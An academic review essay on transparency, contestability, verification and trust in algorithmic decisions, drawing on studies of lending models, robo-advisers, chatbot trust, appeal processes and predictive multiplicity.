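In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) object specifically to merging transparency with explanation. Writing about the draft of the European Union's AI Act, they distinguish two ways of being open. Under a *logic of disclosure*, outsiders see the documents or data themselves, with little or no mediation. Under a *logic of communication*, whoever holds the information chooses what to say about it and keeps the information itself hidden. They argue that debates about AI have shifted from disclosure to communication. Because black-box models are hard to understand, people ask for explanations, and once a company supplies them, it seems to have less reason to disclose anything.

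In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a learning algorithm to help assess claims. The algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. Officials told people who tried to challenge the system that they couldn't access the algorithm's inputs, and reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so".

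Contestability can need verification. If the lender says our applicant's debts were the problem, she can't tell whether this is true, so someone else has to be able to compare the explanation with the model. Busuioc and colleagues expect journalists, lawyers, academics and campaign groups, rather than ordinary citizens, to examine what is disclosed and raise the alarm. They then expect courts or parliaments to act.

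They keep transparency and accountability apart, however, so it would be a mistake to count them as opponents of separation. They call transparency a necessary first step that achieves nothing unless somebody questions what it reveals and can impose consequences. They think the two ought to be distinct and that institutions have harmed the public by blurring them.

A defender of separation can accept nearly all of this and have auditors test whether the lender's explanations match its model. That would work only if someone asked them to run that test. In the earlier example, the auditor confirmed the lender's claims about accuracy and ethnicity, which could both be true even if every explanation the lender sent out was misleading. If regulators plan audits only to check the model's performance, auditors may never examine the explanations that applicants depend on.

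### Who gains power from an explanation

In *Beyond Transparency*, which is about governments' use of algorithms, the political theorist Pamuk asks who gains power when the state explains itself. Explanations are supposed to give people *power to* do things, but Pamuk argues that they can also give the explainer *power over* the person who receives them.

In her view, counterfactual explanations make people depend on the state. Officials or their software choose which counterfactual to send, and the recipient has to accept it on authority because it doesn't explain why the system works as it does. She imagines a child protection agency that uses an algorithm to tell parents how to keep their child, for example by quitting alcohol or moving house. The parents could hardly refuse, even if the advice made no sense to them.

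Transparency about the model, by contrast, makes people depend on experts. The disclosures are too technical for most citizens, so experts have to interpret them, and these experts often work for the company that built the system. They can choose what the public hears, and the public has few ways to hold them to account.

Pamuk's alternative is a *system-level justification*. She lists five things that a government could justify:

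1. why an individual received a particular decision
2. the decision rule
3. the choice of what the system optimises
4. how, and how well, developers trained it to do that
5. its effects on different groups and on relations between them.

Counterfactuals and transparency deal mainly with the individual decision and the rule. Pamuk wants officials to defend the remaining three in public, by standards that citizens can debate politically.

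Pamuk's main success story is the algorithm that set A-level grades in the United Kingdom in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled the exams. The algorithm, which did not use machine learning, relied on each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. By her account, the algorithm broke no law, and no individual file needed to contain an error. But once the government had explained its choices, including its aim of limiting grade inflation, people could trace the pattern of losses to them. Protests followed, two senior officials resigned, and the government replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments.

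This is a good example of a challenge that the narrow definition of contestability leaves out, but it is weaker evidence that the government's justifications made the difference. Students already knew what grades to expect, so they could see the damage on results day without any justification, whereas refused borrowers rarely have such a benchmark.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores the risk that a child in a Pennsylvania county will be maltreated, supports Pamuk's point about experts. The county published much of its data and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was racially biased, but the dispute stayed largely among academics. The families most affected had no forum where officials defended the choices behind the tool.

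Pamuk is less convincing on counterfactuals. She discusses "Catch and Revoke", a 2025 US policy under which the State Department used AI to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups and revoked visas. A student might learn from a counterfactual explanation that she would have kept her visa if she had not posted certain phrases. Pamuk objects that this would frighten others into silence without showing whether the policy was justified. She is probably right if people treat the explanation as advice. But the student could also use it in court as evidence that the government had punished her for lawful speech. Pamuk evaluates counterfactuals almost entirely as recourse, meaning guidance on how to get a different decision in future, and her criticism is much weaker when a person uses one to contest a past decision.

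Defenders of separation can also point out that a system-level justification doesn't help a student whose posts the software confused with someone else's. Pamuk seems to accept this, since she says that political accountability supplements legal challenges. She also distinguishes assessing officials against norms fixed in advance from letting the public decide which standards to apply. An audit is much closer to the first, because an auditor needs a settled claim to check. This distinction helps the case for separation, because when people dispute the standard itself, verification can inform them but can't settle the dispute.

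### One justification for several purposes

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that one property, *justifiability*, serves fair procedure, trust and contestability better than transparency does. They define it as an algorithm's ability to give people an understanding of why its decision is correct.

One tool can have several distinct uses, and a justification may not serve trust and contestability equally well. Take the vegan patient whose case the hospital's model got wrong. "Vegan diets often contain too little iron" is a good justification in most cases. It helps this patient only because he knows about his blood disorder and can say why the justification doesn't apply to him. A patient who didn't know about his disorder would find it as persuasive as if it did apply, and would be less likely to complain than if he had been given no justification.

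A hospital or lender that chose justifications for their persuasiveness could gain trust and receive fewer challenges, including fewer valid ones. To support both trust and contestability, a justification has to be specific enough for the person to notice errors in it. "Your debts are too high for your income" is better than "your overall profile did not meet our criteria", because an applicant can check the first statement against her bank statements.

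### Contestation as a practice

Hirsbrunner and Kleemann think researchers pay too much attention to the features of systems and too little to what people do. They treat contestation as a *social practice*, a concept they take from the theorist Theodore Schatzki. A practice depends on shared know-how, on rules, and on the aims and feelings that go with it. In contestation, people must know how to challenge a system, only some kinds of challenge count as legitimate, and challengers have different motives. A lender could add an appeals button and still have no practice of contestation if applicants didn't know what to write and staff saw every appeal as a nuisance.

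On this view, contestation starts long before anyone is refused. Developers and outside groups can dispute design choices before a system is built, and people may also reject the use of AI for a task altogether. Contestation also overlaps with quality control and whistleblowing. Suppose a loan officer notices that the model keeps refusing seasonal workers who look like good risks. Telling the developers is quality control, arguing for approving one of the workers is contesting a decision, and going to the regulator after her managers ignore her is whistleblowing. In each case she relies on the same observation and much the same evidence.

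The evidence for this account is thin. Hirsbrunner and Kleemann draw on their work in AI projects, mainly one that developed AI methods for police intelligence in Germany. Ethicists and legal scholars made up a third of that project's consortium. Hirsbrunner and Kleemann acknowledge that practices around AI are still emerging and are easier to imagine or propose than to observe.

The loan officer's three actions still succeed under different conditions. Quality control succeeds if the model improves, contestation if the worker gets a correct decision, and whistleblowing if someone outside can act on the problem. A lender that sent all three to one office could log the officer's report as a model fault, fix the model six months later and leave the worker's loan refused.

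Complete separation has the opposite problem. An appeals office that only reopens individual files might reverse 50 refusals of seasonal workers without anyone telling the developers, while hundreds of others who never appealed stayed refused. A lender could avoid both problems by having the appeals office decide each case and then send its findings to the people who test the model. The testers would then send back a list of other applicants affected by the same fault.

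## Whether checks and appeal rights create trust

A lender that tests its model, lets an auditor examine it and reconsiders disputed refusals has done much to deserve trust, but people may still not trust it. Experiments so far suggest that assurances about testing do little to change people's trust. The evidence on appeals is mixed and mostly concerns how fair a process seems. How much this matters depends on what trust is, and philosophers disagree about that.

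### What trust adds to reliance

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, imagines a thief whose planned burglary depends on a homeowner leaving at 9am on Monday, as she always does. The thief relies on the homeowner but doesn't trust her, whereas a patient who has seen the same doctor for 15 years both relies on and trusts that doctor.

Philosophers disagree about what the patient's attitude has that Stan's lacks. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that to trust someone is to rely on their good will towards you, and not just on their habits or fears. Russell Hardin holds that trusting someone requires believing that they take your interests into account because they are yours. Others say that you rely on someone when you predict what they will do, and trust them when you judge that they ought to do it.

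A lending model has no good will or obligations, so on these accounts nobody can trust it, however well it performs. Hatherley concludes that the phrase "trustworthy AI" rests on a conceptual mistake and that "reliable AI" would be better.

If Baier is right, an audit of the model can't show that the lender has good will. It shows that the model predicts repayment well, which is a bit like showing that the homeowner always leaves at 9am. Evidence of good will would have to come from how the lender behaves. Voluntarily setting up an appeals process might count. One required by law is much weaker evidence, although it may protect applicants just as well.

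### Trusting the people behind the system

Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that nobody can trust AI or should need to. Trust, in her view, is a relationship between peers, and software is not a peer. People can instead find out how likely a system is to do its job and hold its makers and owners to account if it causes damage. For example, she writes that after each fatal driverless car crash, the public knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did, because the company had kept records. She also warns that companies will try to escape liability by blaming the autonomy of their software.

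The philosopher Pepijn Al (2023) argues in *(E)-Trust and Its Function* that trust helps people cope with being vulnerable, and that it can do this only if the trusted party can respond to it. On this account, the institutions and animals that people already trust may be able to respond, but narrow AI systems can't. Al therefore recommends that people trust those who can respond to trust and take responsibility. A lender can do both. If it learns that borrowers count on it to correct mistaken refusals, it can hire more reviewers for that reason.

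Margit Sutrop similarly holds that trust in AI is really trust in the people who develop and use it. A common objection is that the makers of a system that learns can't always foresee what it will do. This objection doesn't seem very strong in the loan case, because a borrower who trusts a lender expects it to watch its model and correct mistakes, which the lender can do without having foreseen each one.

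### Whether tested reliability is enough

*Computational reliabilism* is the view that people can be justified in believing a system's outputs because a reliable process produced them, even if nobody can explain how the process works. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) describe three kinds of evidence for reliability: technical performance, the scientific knowledge built into the system, and debate among experts about its outputs. For instance, when an AI system proposed the drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, other researchers pointed out that it could increase herpes infections in some patients. The team behind the system then became more cautious about recommending the drug for those patients.

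Durán and Pozzi also raise two objections. A diagnostic system that tells a cancer patient he is healthy can still be reliable overall, and it is unclear whether his doctors should keep relying on it. Nobody has all the relevant evidence of a system's reliability, so people may give too much weight to the little they have.

Reliabilism and Baier's account mostly answer different questions. Durán and Pozzi use reliabilism to explain when people may rely on a system, and they deal separately with anything trust adds. The two views conflict only if trust is nothing more than justified reliance. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton, whom Hatherley quotes, considers that possibility. He writes that if trusting a model only means expecting it to do its job well, high enough accuracy ought to make it trustworthy.

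Durán and Pozzi's counterexample is a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with a reported accuracy of about 95%. A judge who jailed people because of the shape of their noses would act unjustly, however accurate the network was. The example is convincing, but it has little to do with good will. The network is unfit for sentencing because a conviction needs evidence of what the person did. So one can accept that tested reliability isn't enough without accepting Baier's view of what else is needed.

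The philosopher Onora O'Neill avoids much of this dispute by arguing, in her 2002 Reith Lectures and later work, that the aim should be trustworthiness, along with evidence that lets people judge who is trustworthy. She thinks more trust is not a sensible aim in itself, because people can trust those who don't deserve it. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualifications. Her patients probably trusted her, but they needed somebody to check her degree, and more trust would only have made things worse.

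O'Neill's argument also suggests judging the results of trust experiments by whether the evidence leads people to trust good systems more than bad ones, since a rise in average trust isn't necessarily good.

### Supporting trust, replacing it or moving it

Verification can support trust by giving people a reason for it. A borrower who learns that the lender's claims passed an audit has a better reason to trust the lender than a borrower who has only seen its advertising.

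Verification can also replace trust. *Never trust, always verify* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) describes *zero trust*, an approach from network security in which every user must repeatedly prove their identity and permissions, even inside the organisation's network. A regulator who could inspect every loan decision as the lender made it would similarly have little need to trust the lender.

Andrea Ferrario and colleagues define the simplest form of trust in AI as relying on a system without monitoring it. Their example is a doctor who checks a system's treatment recommendations at first and stops after enough good ones. On this account, checking can lead to trust but ends when trust begins. Durán and Pozzi object that the doctor may simply have moved from careful to relaxed reliance, since people rely on many things without continually checking them.

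Hatherley worries that good test results could even weaken trust. If a system diagnoses better than doctors, doctors ought to defer to it, and patients then depend less on a doctor who cares about them and more on a system that can't.

Our loan applicant can't replace trust with monitoring, because she sees only one decision. When she reads that an auditor has confirmed the lender's claims, she has to trust the auditor instead, or whoever checks the auditor. Moving her trust can still help her, since an auditor may have less reason than the lender to mislead her. She also has to believe that the auditor checked the things she is worried about.

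*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this last condition fails. A health insurer uses an AI system to predict people's future illnesses and sets their premiums accordingly. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets all kinds of requirements. A customer could still reasonably distrust it, because the insurer makes more money if the system overestimates her risk. Paaßen and colleagues think her distrust could be justified even if the insurer never overcharges anybody.

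Their example suggests that verification supports trust only as far as the verified claims cover what people fear. A borrower can believe our lender's audit and still reasonably fear how the lender treats late payers, if the audit didn't cover that.

### Whether trusting people check less

If trust means relying without monitoring, people who trust a chatbot more should check its answers less. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, looked for this pattern in an online survey of 153 people, two-thirds of whom used chatbots daily. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they generally trusted the chatbot's answers and that they double-checked information before acting on it. The correlation between the ratings was .01, with a 95% confidence interval from −.15 to .17. About 67% agreed that they double-checked, and 37% agreed that they trusted the answers.

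This makes a strong negative relationship unlikely, but a weak one would fit the data. Five respondents gave the same rating to every item, which suggests they weren't paying attention. Without them, the correlation was −.12, with an interval from −.28 to .04. Pyae treats this as the same null result. It is not statistically significant, but it is also roughly what we'd expect if trusting people checked slightly less.

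The study also measured each attitude with a single question, which adds noise and tends to pull correlations towards zero. It relied on participants' own reports of their checking habits and did not observe what they did. About 70% of participants were students and three-quarters came from computing or engineering, so the result may not apply to people who know less about how chatbots fail.

Even if the true correlation were zero, two effects could be cancelling out. Distrust may lead people to check, and checks that turn out well may lead them to trust. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these effects. Pyae's respondents were also checking individual answers, so the survey provides little direct evidence on whether auditing a whole system creates trust.

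The written comments are in some ways more informative. One respondent usually trusted the chatbot after giving it all the necessary data, but always checked its response. Pyae compares this kind of checking to proofreading. An accountant who trusts her own arithmetic may still add up a column twice because mistakes are expensive and checking is quick. If people can trust a system and still routinely check it, Ferrario and colleagues' definition doesn't match how they use the word "trust".

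### A proof that barely affected trust

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested assurances about a whole system. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and choosing how much of it to let an online bank's adviser invest. For three groups, the adviser was a robo-adviser, a program that chooses and manages investments. One group received no information about its quality. Another read that TÜV, an organisation well known in Germany for inspecting cars, had certified it. The third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed it worked correctly. A fourth group had a human adviser.

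| | No assurance | Certified | Formally verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Average sense of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |
| Mean investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 |

The three groups differed significantly only in how well they felt they understood the adviser. The median investment was €15,000 higher, so Tausch and colleagues suggest that people may have acted on the proof without reporting more trust. This evidence is weak because neither of their two statistical tests found a significant difference in investment. People also favoured round numbers such as €50,000 and €80,000, so the median can shift a lot when only a few people choose differently.

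Participants then read that over five imaginary years their money had either grown by 10% a year or shrunk by 3% a year, with half given each result. Trust was much higher after a gain than after a loss, by about 1.25 standard deviations, even though the text had said that the market contributed to the result. So a single outcome that might have been luck strongly affected people's trust, although a proof had barely changed it.

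Participants may have had some reason to ignore the proof. A proof can show, for example, that a robo-adviser will never recommend a risky portfolio to a cautious client, but that doesn't show that it will make anyone money. The descriptions also contained disclaimers. Participants in the certified group read that certification did not ensure that the robo-adviser functioned correctly, which gave them little reason to trust it more.

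The experiment has two larger weaknesses. The money was imaginary, so participants risked nothing, and trust matters most when people have something to lose. The researchers also didn't test whether participants had noticed or understood the assurances, since their only control question was about who managed the portfolio.

Earlier research on labels is mixed. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which AI certification labels had no effect on trust, and 2016 research in which seals on shopping websites increased it. One proposed explanation is that a seal helps only when people consider a site fairly untrustworthy to begin with. People can also read too much into a seal. In a 1999 study, shoppers took a seal for sound business and security practices as a sign that the products were good.

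What people say about certification is a poor guide to its effects. In survey data from 2020, about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser. Answers like these don't show that a published audit will bring a lender more customers.

### When wrong answers come with good explanations

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied misplaced trust in AI answers. Each of 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were correct. The other 30 were wrong, and a language model had written a plausible case for each. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on.

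Fan, Zhang and Yuan emphasise that people trusted wrong answers almost as much as correct ones, with averages of 4.53 and 4.59. But these averages cover only the cases where participants said they relied on the explanation, about 65% of the total. They leave out participants who used their own knowledge, whose trust averaged 5.76 for correct answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. Across all cases, people trusted correct answers slightly more, by 0.37 points.

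On easy questions, people trusted correct answers more than wrong ones, with average ratings of 4.98 and 3.69. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more, by 0.20 points. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine, where wrong answers scored 5.10 and correct ones 4.76. By O'Neill's standard, the explanations failed people where they most needed help, on questions whose answers they couldn't easily judge themselves.

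Citations and statistics increased trust more consistently than other kinds of evidence, and the two most misleading styles of explanation both used them. People seem to trust an answer more when it looks checkable, even if they don't check it. A lender might therefore gain more trust by filling its letters with references and figures than by passing an audit, although nobody has shown that this effect carries over to lending.

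The experiment probably overstates how easily people are misled in everyday use. The researchers discarded the explanations that another AI model had rated least trustworthy, three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and participants had nothing at stake. Every answer came with an explanation, so the experiment couldn't measure how much trust the explanations added.

### A checker the students knew

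Trust was more closely tied to a check in *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026), a study of a first-year economics course at a British university. For half of the course, students received AI-generated podcasts, study guides and answers to common questions. A graduate teaching assistant who led their tutorials checked all of the material before release, and it was labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". Afterwards, a research assistant interviewed 36 students or collected their feedback.

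One student said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA", meaning the teaching assistant. Another had been half-listening and waiting for a mistake, but relaxed after learning about the check. Verification led these students to trust the verifier rather than the AI. They trusted the material because somebody they knew had vouched for it.

The students also didn't all stop checking. One said the label had made him more critical, because he no longer had to ask whether the material was right and could ask about its depth instead. Verification and trust seem to have been compatible here, unlike in zero trust.

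The interviews are only suggestive, because the researchers worked from notes rather than recordings and students may have been polite about a teacher they liked. Nobody received the same material without the check, so the study can't show how much difference the check made. Dang and Nguyen also compared exam marks, which measure learning rather than trust.

Dang and Nguyen suspect that an anonymous checker would have less influence. That might help explain why TÜV's certificate had so little effect on trust in the robo-adviser. Most Germans know TÜV, but they don't know anybody there who would vouch for the program in person. But the two studies differ in many other ways, so this explanation is little more than a guess.

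Personal trust in a checker creates its own risk. Producing and checking a week's material took about half an hour. If a university generated ten times as much without giving the teaching assistant more time, her checks would become cursory while the label stayed the same, and students who trusted her would have no way of noticing. Dang and Nguyen recommend keeping a record of who checked what, and when.

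### Appeals and the feeling of fairness

Most research on appeals has measured whether people think a process is fair, which may not be the same as whether they trust it. According to older work in organisational psychology, summarised in *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), people see a procedure as fairer if they have a legitimate way to contest the result. Having one can also affect whether they accept the decision and what they think of the organisation behind it. People see an appeal as less fair if it goes back to whoever made the original decision.

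Early experiments with algorithms gave conflicting results. *Fair and Responsible AI* describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided things up within a group. Participants thought the outcome was fairer if they could correct or appeal it. But Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2020 that none of the appeal designs they tested for social media moderation made the system seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal. One possible reason for the difference is that people who can correct an outcome have some control over it, whereas someone appealing to a large platform can only ask for a change and wait for a decision.

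In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) criticises researchers for studying explanations in isolation and argues that they should study how explanations and the right to contest decisions together affect perceived fairness. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports that, in an experiment Yurrita and her colleagues published in 2023, a right to contest made the procedure seem fairer, but there was no evidence that human oversight did. If this holds for lending, letting applicants ask a loan officer to review a decision may do more for the lender's reputation than putting the officer in charge of the model.

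Less research has examined whether perceived fairness leads to trust. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the existing experiments, found only a few studies of the effects of perceived fairness, several of which linked it to trust. But trust could also affect perceived fairness, because people who already trust a company may be more likely to see its decisions as fair.

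*AppealMod* (2023) reports a trial, using real appeals, of a new process that requires more of people banned from an online community before a moderator considers their case. Moderators responded to 80% of completed appeals, compared with 60% under the old process. Some of this difference may have arisen because less serious appellants gave up. The paper suggests that users who complete the process may also see it as fairer, but response rates don't measure perceived fairness, and extra steps can make a process seem less fair.

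People interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) considered appeals and other forms of accountability essential to users' trust in platforms. But one of them called efforts to improve moderation and efforts to improve how people see it "often orthogonal".

This is a particular problem for appeals because few people use them. If refused applicants appealed at the same rate as Medicare Advantage patients did in 2024, 11.5%, then 3,450 of our lender's 30,000 refused applicants would go through a review. The other 26,550 would know the appeals process only from a paragraph in their refusal letter, and a lender that never reversed a decision could send them the same paragraph. To find out whether appeal rights help people place their trust well, researchers would need to test whether people can tell a process that corrects mistakes from one that doesn't.

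### Missed signals and real differences

People who trust a verified system no more than an unverified one may have missed that it was verified, or they may have understood this and based their attitude on other things. Only the second case is good evidence that trust and verification are separate.

The robo-adviser experiment doesn't show which of these happened. People who read about the proof felt that they understood the adviser better, so at least some of them probably noticed it. But they may not have understood what the proof guarantees, and Tausch and colleagues think limited understanding may explain their result. The hard questions in the experiment on misleading explanations are a clearer case of a missed signal. Participants saw a confident explanation whether the answer was right or wrong, and often had no way to tell which it was. Their mistakes show that people can trust what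 isn't trustworthy, as Alemi's patients presumably did, but not that they would ignore good evidence if they had it.

Pyae's respondents knew whether they checked, so those who both trusted and checked show that trust is separate from the practice of checking. The near-zero correlation adds little to this. The health insurance example makes a stronger case for separating trust from certification, because the customer can fully understand the certificate and still have good reason for distrust. It is a thought experiment, so it shows that such distrust would be reasonable but not how common it is.

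The appeals experiments do little to settle whether trust and contestability are separate requirements. Where a right to appeal didn't improve people's opinion of a system, they may have thought contestability was irrelevant, or they may have doubted that anyone would read their appeal. The students' comments suggest that trust can depend heavily on verification when people know who did the checking.

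Researchers could test more directly whether verification affects trust. They could explain to every participant what an audit of a lender covers, make sure that everyone has understood, and then show some of them a passed audit and others a failed one. If both groups trusted the lender equally, their trust would not have depended on the audit's result, even though they understood it. If the group shown the passed audit trusted the lender much more, the weak effects of labels so far would look more like a result of poor communication.

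## Whether explanations let people challenge a decision

Many writers expect an explanation of a refusal to help the applicant challenge it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists this as one of three purposes of explanations, along with helping people understand a decision and get a better one in future. When a lender refuses a loan, a counterfactual tells the applicant some of the facts the decision depended on, so she can dispute them, and the lender can produce one without revealing how its model works. But as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, Wachter and her co-authors didn't specify when a challenge based on a counterfactual ought to succeed.

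To challenge a decision, a person has to show that the model shouldn't have done what the explanation describes. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, examine how people get from the explanation to the challenge, which they usually do by intuition. If a loan applicant learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, she suspects a fault because this seems backwards to her.

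Selbst and Barocas argue that making a model readable doesn't help if people can't judge whether the rule they read is sensible. This can be hard to judge because companies use machine learning partly to find patterns that nobody would have guessed, so a strange pattern may still be a true one. Selbst and Barocas recommend that developers also document how they built the model, including the options they considered and rejected.

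### What an applicant would have to show

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what an applicant could prove if her intuitions were correct. They distinguish four levels of error, from the strongest ground for overturning a refusal to the weakest.

| Level | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | The lender refused her, but she would have repaid |
| Epistemically contestable | The lender refused her, but people with her features repay often enough to meet its threshold |
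| Somewhere contestable | The model makes the wrong decision about some applicant similar to her |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model gives some applicant similar to her the wrong probability |

The first two concern her own refusal, and a lender that accepts its own rules should reverse a decision that is wrong in either way. The other two give the lender little reason to reverse its decision, because almost every model makes mistakes about some people.

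If the lender's data about an applicant is correct, an epistemic error about her implies both of the weaker errors, because she counts as similar to herself. A normative error doesn't imply an epistemic one, because a lender can follow its own threshold and still refuse someone who would have repaid.

### Why common explanations point only to nearby errors

Freiesleben and colleagues tested three popular kinds of explanation, each paired with an intuition that people commonly use to judge decisions.

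*Counterfactual explanations* fit the intuition that similar people should get the same decision. In one example, a model trained on records of 1,000 German borrowers refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 units of currency, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. If the two applications deserve the same answer, the model got exactly one of them wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show which.

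A simplified version of one of their counterexamples shows how the error can be in the decision on the other application. Suppose a single number x describes each applicant and equals their true probability of repayment. The lender approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 50%. Its model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so it approves applicants with x between 0.25 and 0.75.

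| | True probability | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant, x = 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual, x = 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |

The applicant is right that the lender should treat these two cases alike. But the error she has found is the approval, so a lender that corrected it would refuse both.

The intuition can also be wrong, because a close counterfactual may mean only that the applicant is near the threshold. Any threshold separates some people who are nearly identical. If it is set at 50%, even a perfect model would approve someone at 50.1% and refuse someone at 49.9%.

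*LIME* estimates how each feature raises or lowers the model's score for people like the applicant. It generates many made-up applicants who differ slightly from her, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. For the same German applicant, the requested amount had a positive weight, meaning that a larger request raised the score, although most people would expect it to lower the score.

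If they are right, and the formula follows the model closely enough that its average squared error is smaller than the variance that the feature's own term contributes, the model must give somebody nearby the wrong probability. But a wrong probability needn't produce a wrong decision. In the example with x, the model's estimate falls as x rises from 0.5 to 0.7, although the true probability rises. LIME would detect this conflict for someone at 0.6, whose true probability is 60% but whom the model scores at 80%. Every decision in that range is still correct, because both the true and estimated probabilities are above 50%.

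An *anchor* is a short rule for which the model nearly always makes the same decision about people who satisfy it. In the German data, one model refused all 83 training applicants who had a particular checking-account status and wanted a loan for more than 31 months. An applicant might compare this with her own rule, for example that people with enough savings should get long loans. Ten of the training applicants fell under both rules, so if her rule is correct, the model was wrong to refuse them.

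Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that Anchors also reveal only nearby errors, but their argument has a gap. In their counterexample, the intuitive rule covers people below 0.5, but the person is at 0.55 and so falls outside it. If a correct rule covered a refused applicant herself and guaranteed that people like her deserve approval, her refusal would be wrong by definition, and she wouldn't need the anchor to show it. This probably doesn't help many applicants, because few rules about lending hold without exception. For instance, someone with a high salary can have even higher debts.

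### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that three kinds of evidence can justify overturning a decision. The first is *predictive multiplicity*, which occurs when models that perform about equally well overall disagree about one person. Researchers call a collection of such models a *Rashomon set*. The models can differ because developers make many choices in training, some of them arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the process.

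Suppose our lender trains 20 equally good models, of which 13 would refuse the applicant and 7 would approve her. We don't know the epistemically correct decision, but there are only two possibilities:

- If the lender should refuse her, the 7 approving models are wrong.
- If the lender should approve her, the 13 refusing models are wrong.

If 13 of 20 models give a person one outcome and 7 give her the other, at least 7 are wrong about her, whichever outcome is correct. The theorem generalises this result. The probability that a randomly drawn model is wrong about a person is at least the smaller of the two shares, which here is min(0.65, 0.35) = 0.35.

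The theorem bounds the error rate of a model drawn at random, before anyone knows what that model decides. The lender's model has already refused her, so the theorem doesn't imply a 35% chance that her refusal is wrong. If refusal is correct, only the 7 models that the lender didn't use are wrong.

The bound is also the same whichever side the majority is on. If 13 models approved her and 7 refused, it would still be 0.35, but she would have a much better case, because the lender's refusal would match only a minority of its models. With 13 refusals, a lender that followed the majority of its models would still refuse her. So I'd treat a 13–7 split against her as a good reason to review the decision, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues also count multiplicity as a ground for reversal.

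The models can agree and still all be wrong, because they learned from the same loan records. If all 20 refused an applicant, the bound would be zero even if they shared a mistake. For example, the lender's model might score an applicant at 85% when people with her features repay 94% of the time. If the other models make the same error, comparing them won't reveal it.

Small collections of models also tend to understate the disagreement. If equally good models were split evenly about her, samples of 20 would give an average estimate of about 0.41 instead of 0.50, because chance usually makes one side look smaller.

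The result also depends on which models count as equally good. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) counts every model of a given type whose error rate is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. A lender could eliminate disagreement between models by choosing a very small tolerance. Freiesleben and colleagues instead require the models to come from the same selection process, drawn at random and without regard to the applicant's data. This requirement is harder to manipulate, although a lender could still define the process narrowly.

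Measuring disagreement between models can take relatively little computing. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that small sets of models gave good estimates of disagreement if they varied both the training data and the models' settings. In one comparison, a small set gave results close to those from roughly 2 million models.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that Black and colleagues call disagreement between equally accurate models a "crisis of justifiability", because a refused borrower can point to an equally accurate model that would have approved her. The crisis may be smaller where a loan officer makes the final decision, but *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested whether disagreements between models change what human decision-makers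 do.

### Wrong data and missing facts

Incorrect data is the simplest of the three kinds of evidence. A lender's file may count a debt twice, list an old job as current, or include a court judgment against someone else with the same name. If the applicant proves the error, and the model approves her once the lender corrects it, the original refusal was epistemically wrong. This assumes that the model gives the right answer on the correct data, which a lender can hardly deny while continuing to use it.

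To build this case, the applicant has to see her file and find out what the model would decide on the corrected data. Freiesleben and colleagues call the second of these *what-if access*. The applicant chooses a limited number of alternative inputs, and the lender runs the model on them.

The third kind, *overruling evidence*, consists of facts that the model did not use. A student whose essay a detector flags as cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and our applicant might produce years of rent receipts. These facts can show that a refusal was wrong even if it was correct given what the lender knew. The lender usually has no model that takes the new facts into account, so the applicant has to persuade someone that they raise her chance of repaying above the threshold.

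Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of such evidence with a theorem. If a lender makes the best possible predictions both with and without the extra evidence, using it never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. The theorem as stated is true for a 50% threshold but can fail for other thresholds.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying, and 200 applicants look identical, each with a 91% chance. The lender approves them all, and 18 default. Now suppose the lender first learns extra facts that divide them into 100 people with a 95% chance and 100 with an 87% chance. The lender refuses the second group, although 87 of them would have repaid, and 5 people in the first group default. The number of wrong decisions rises from 18 to 92.

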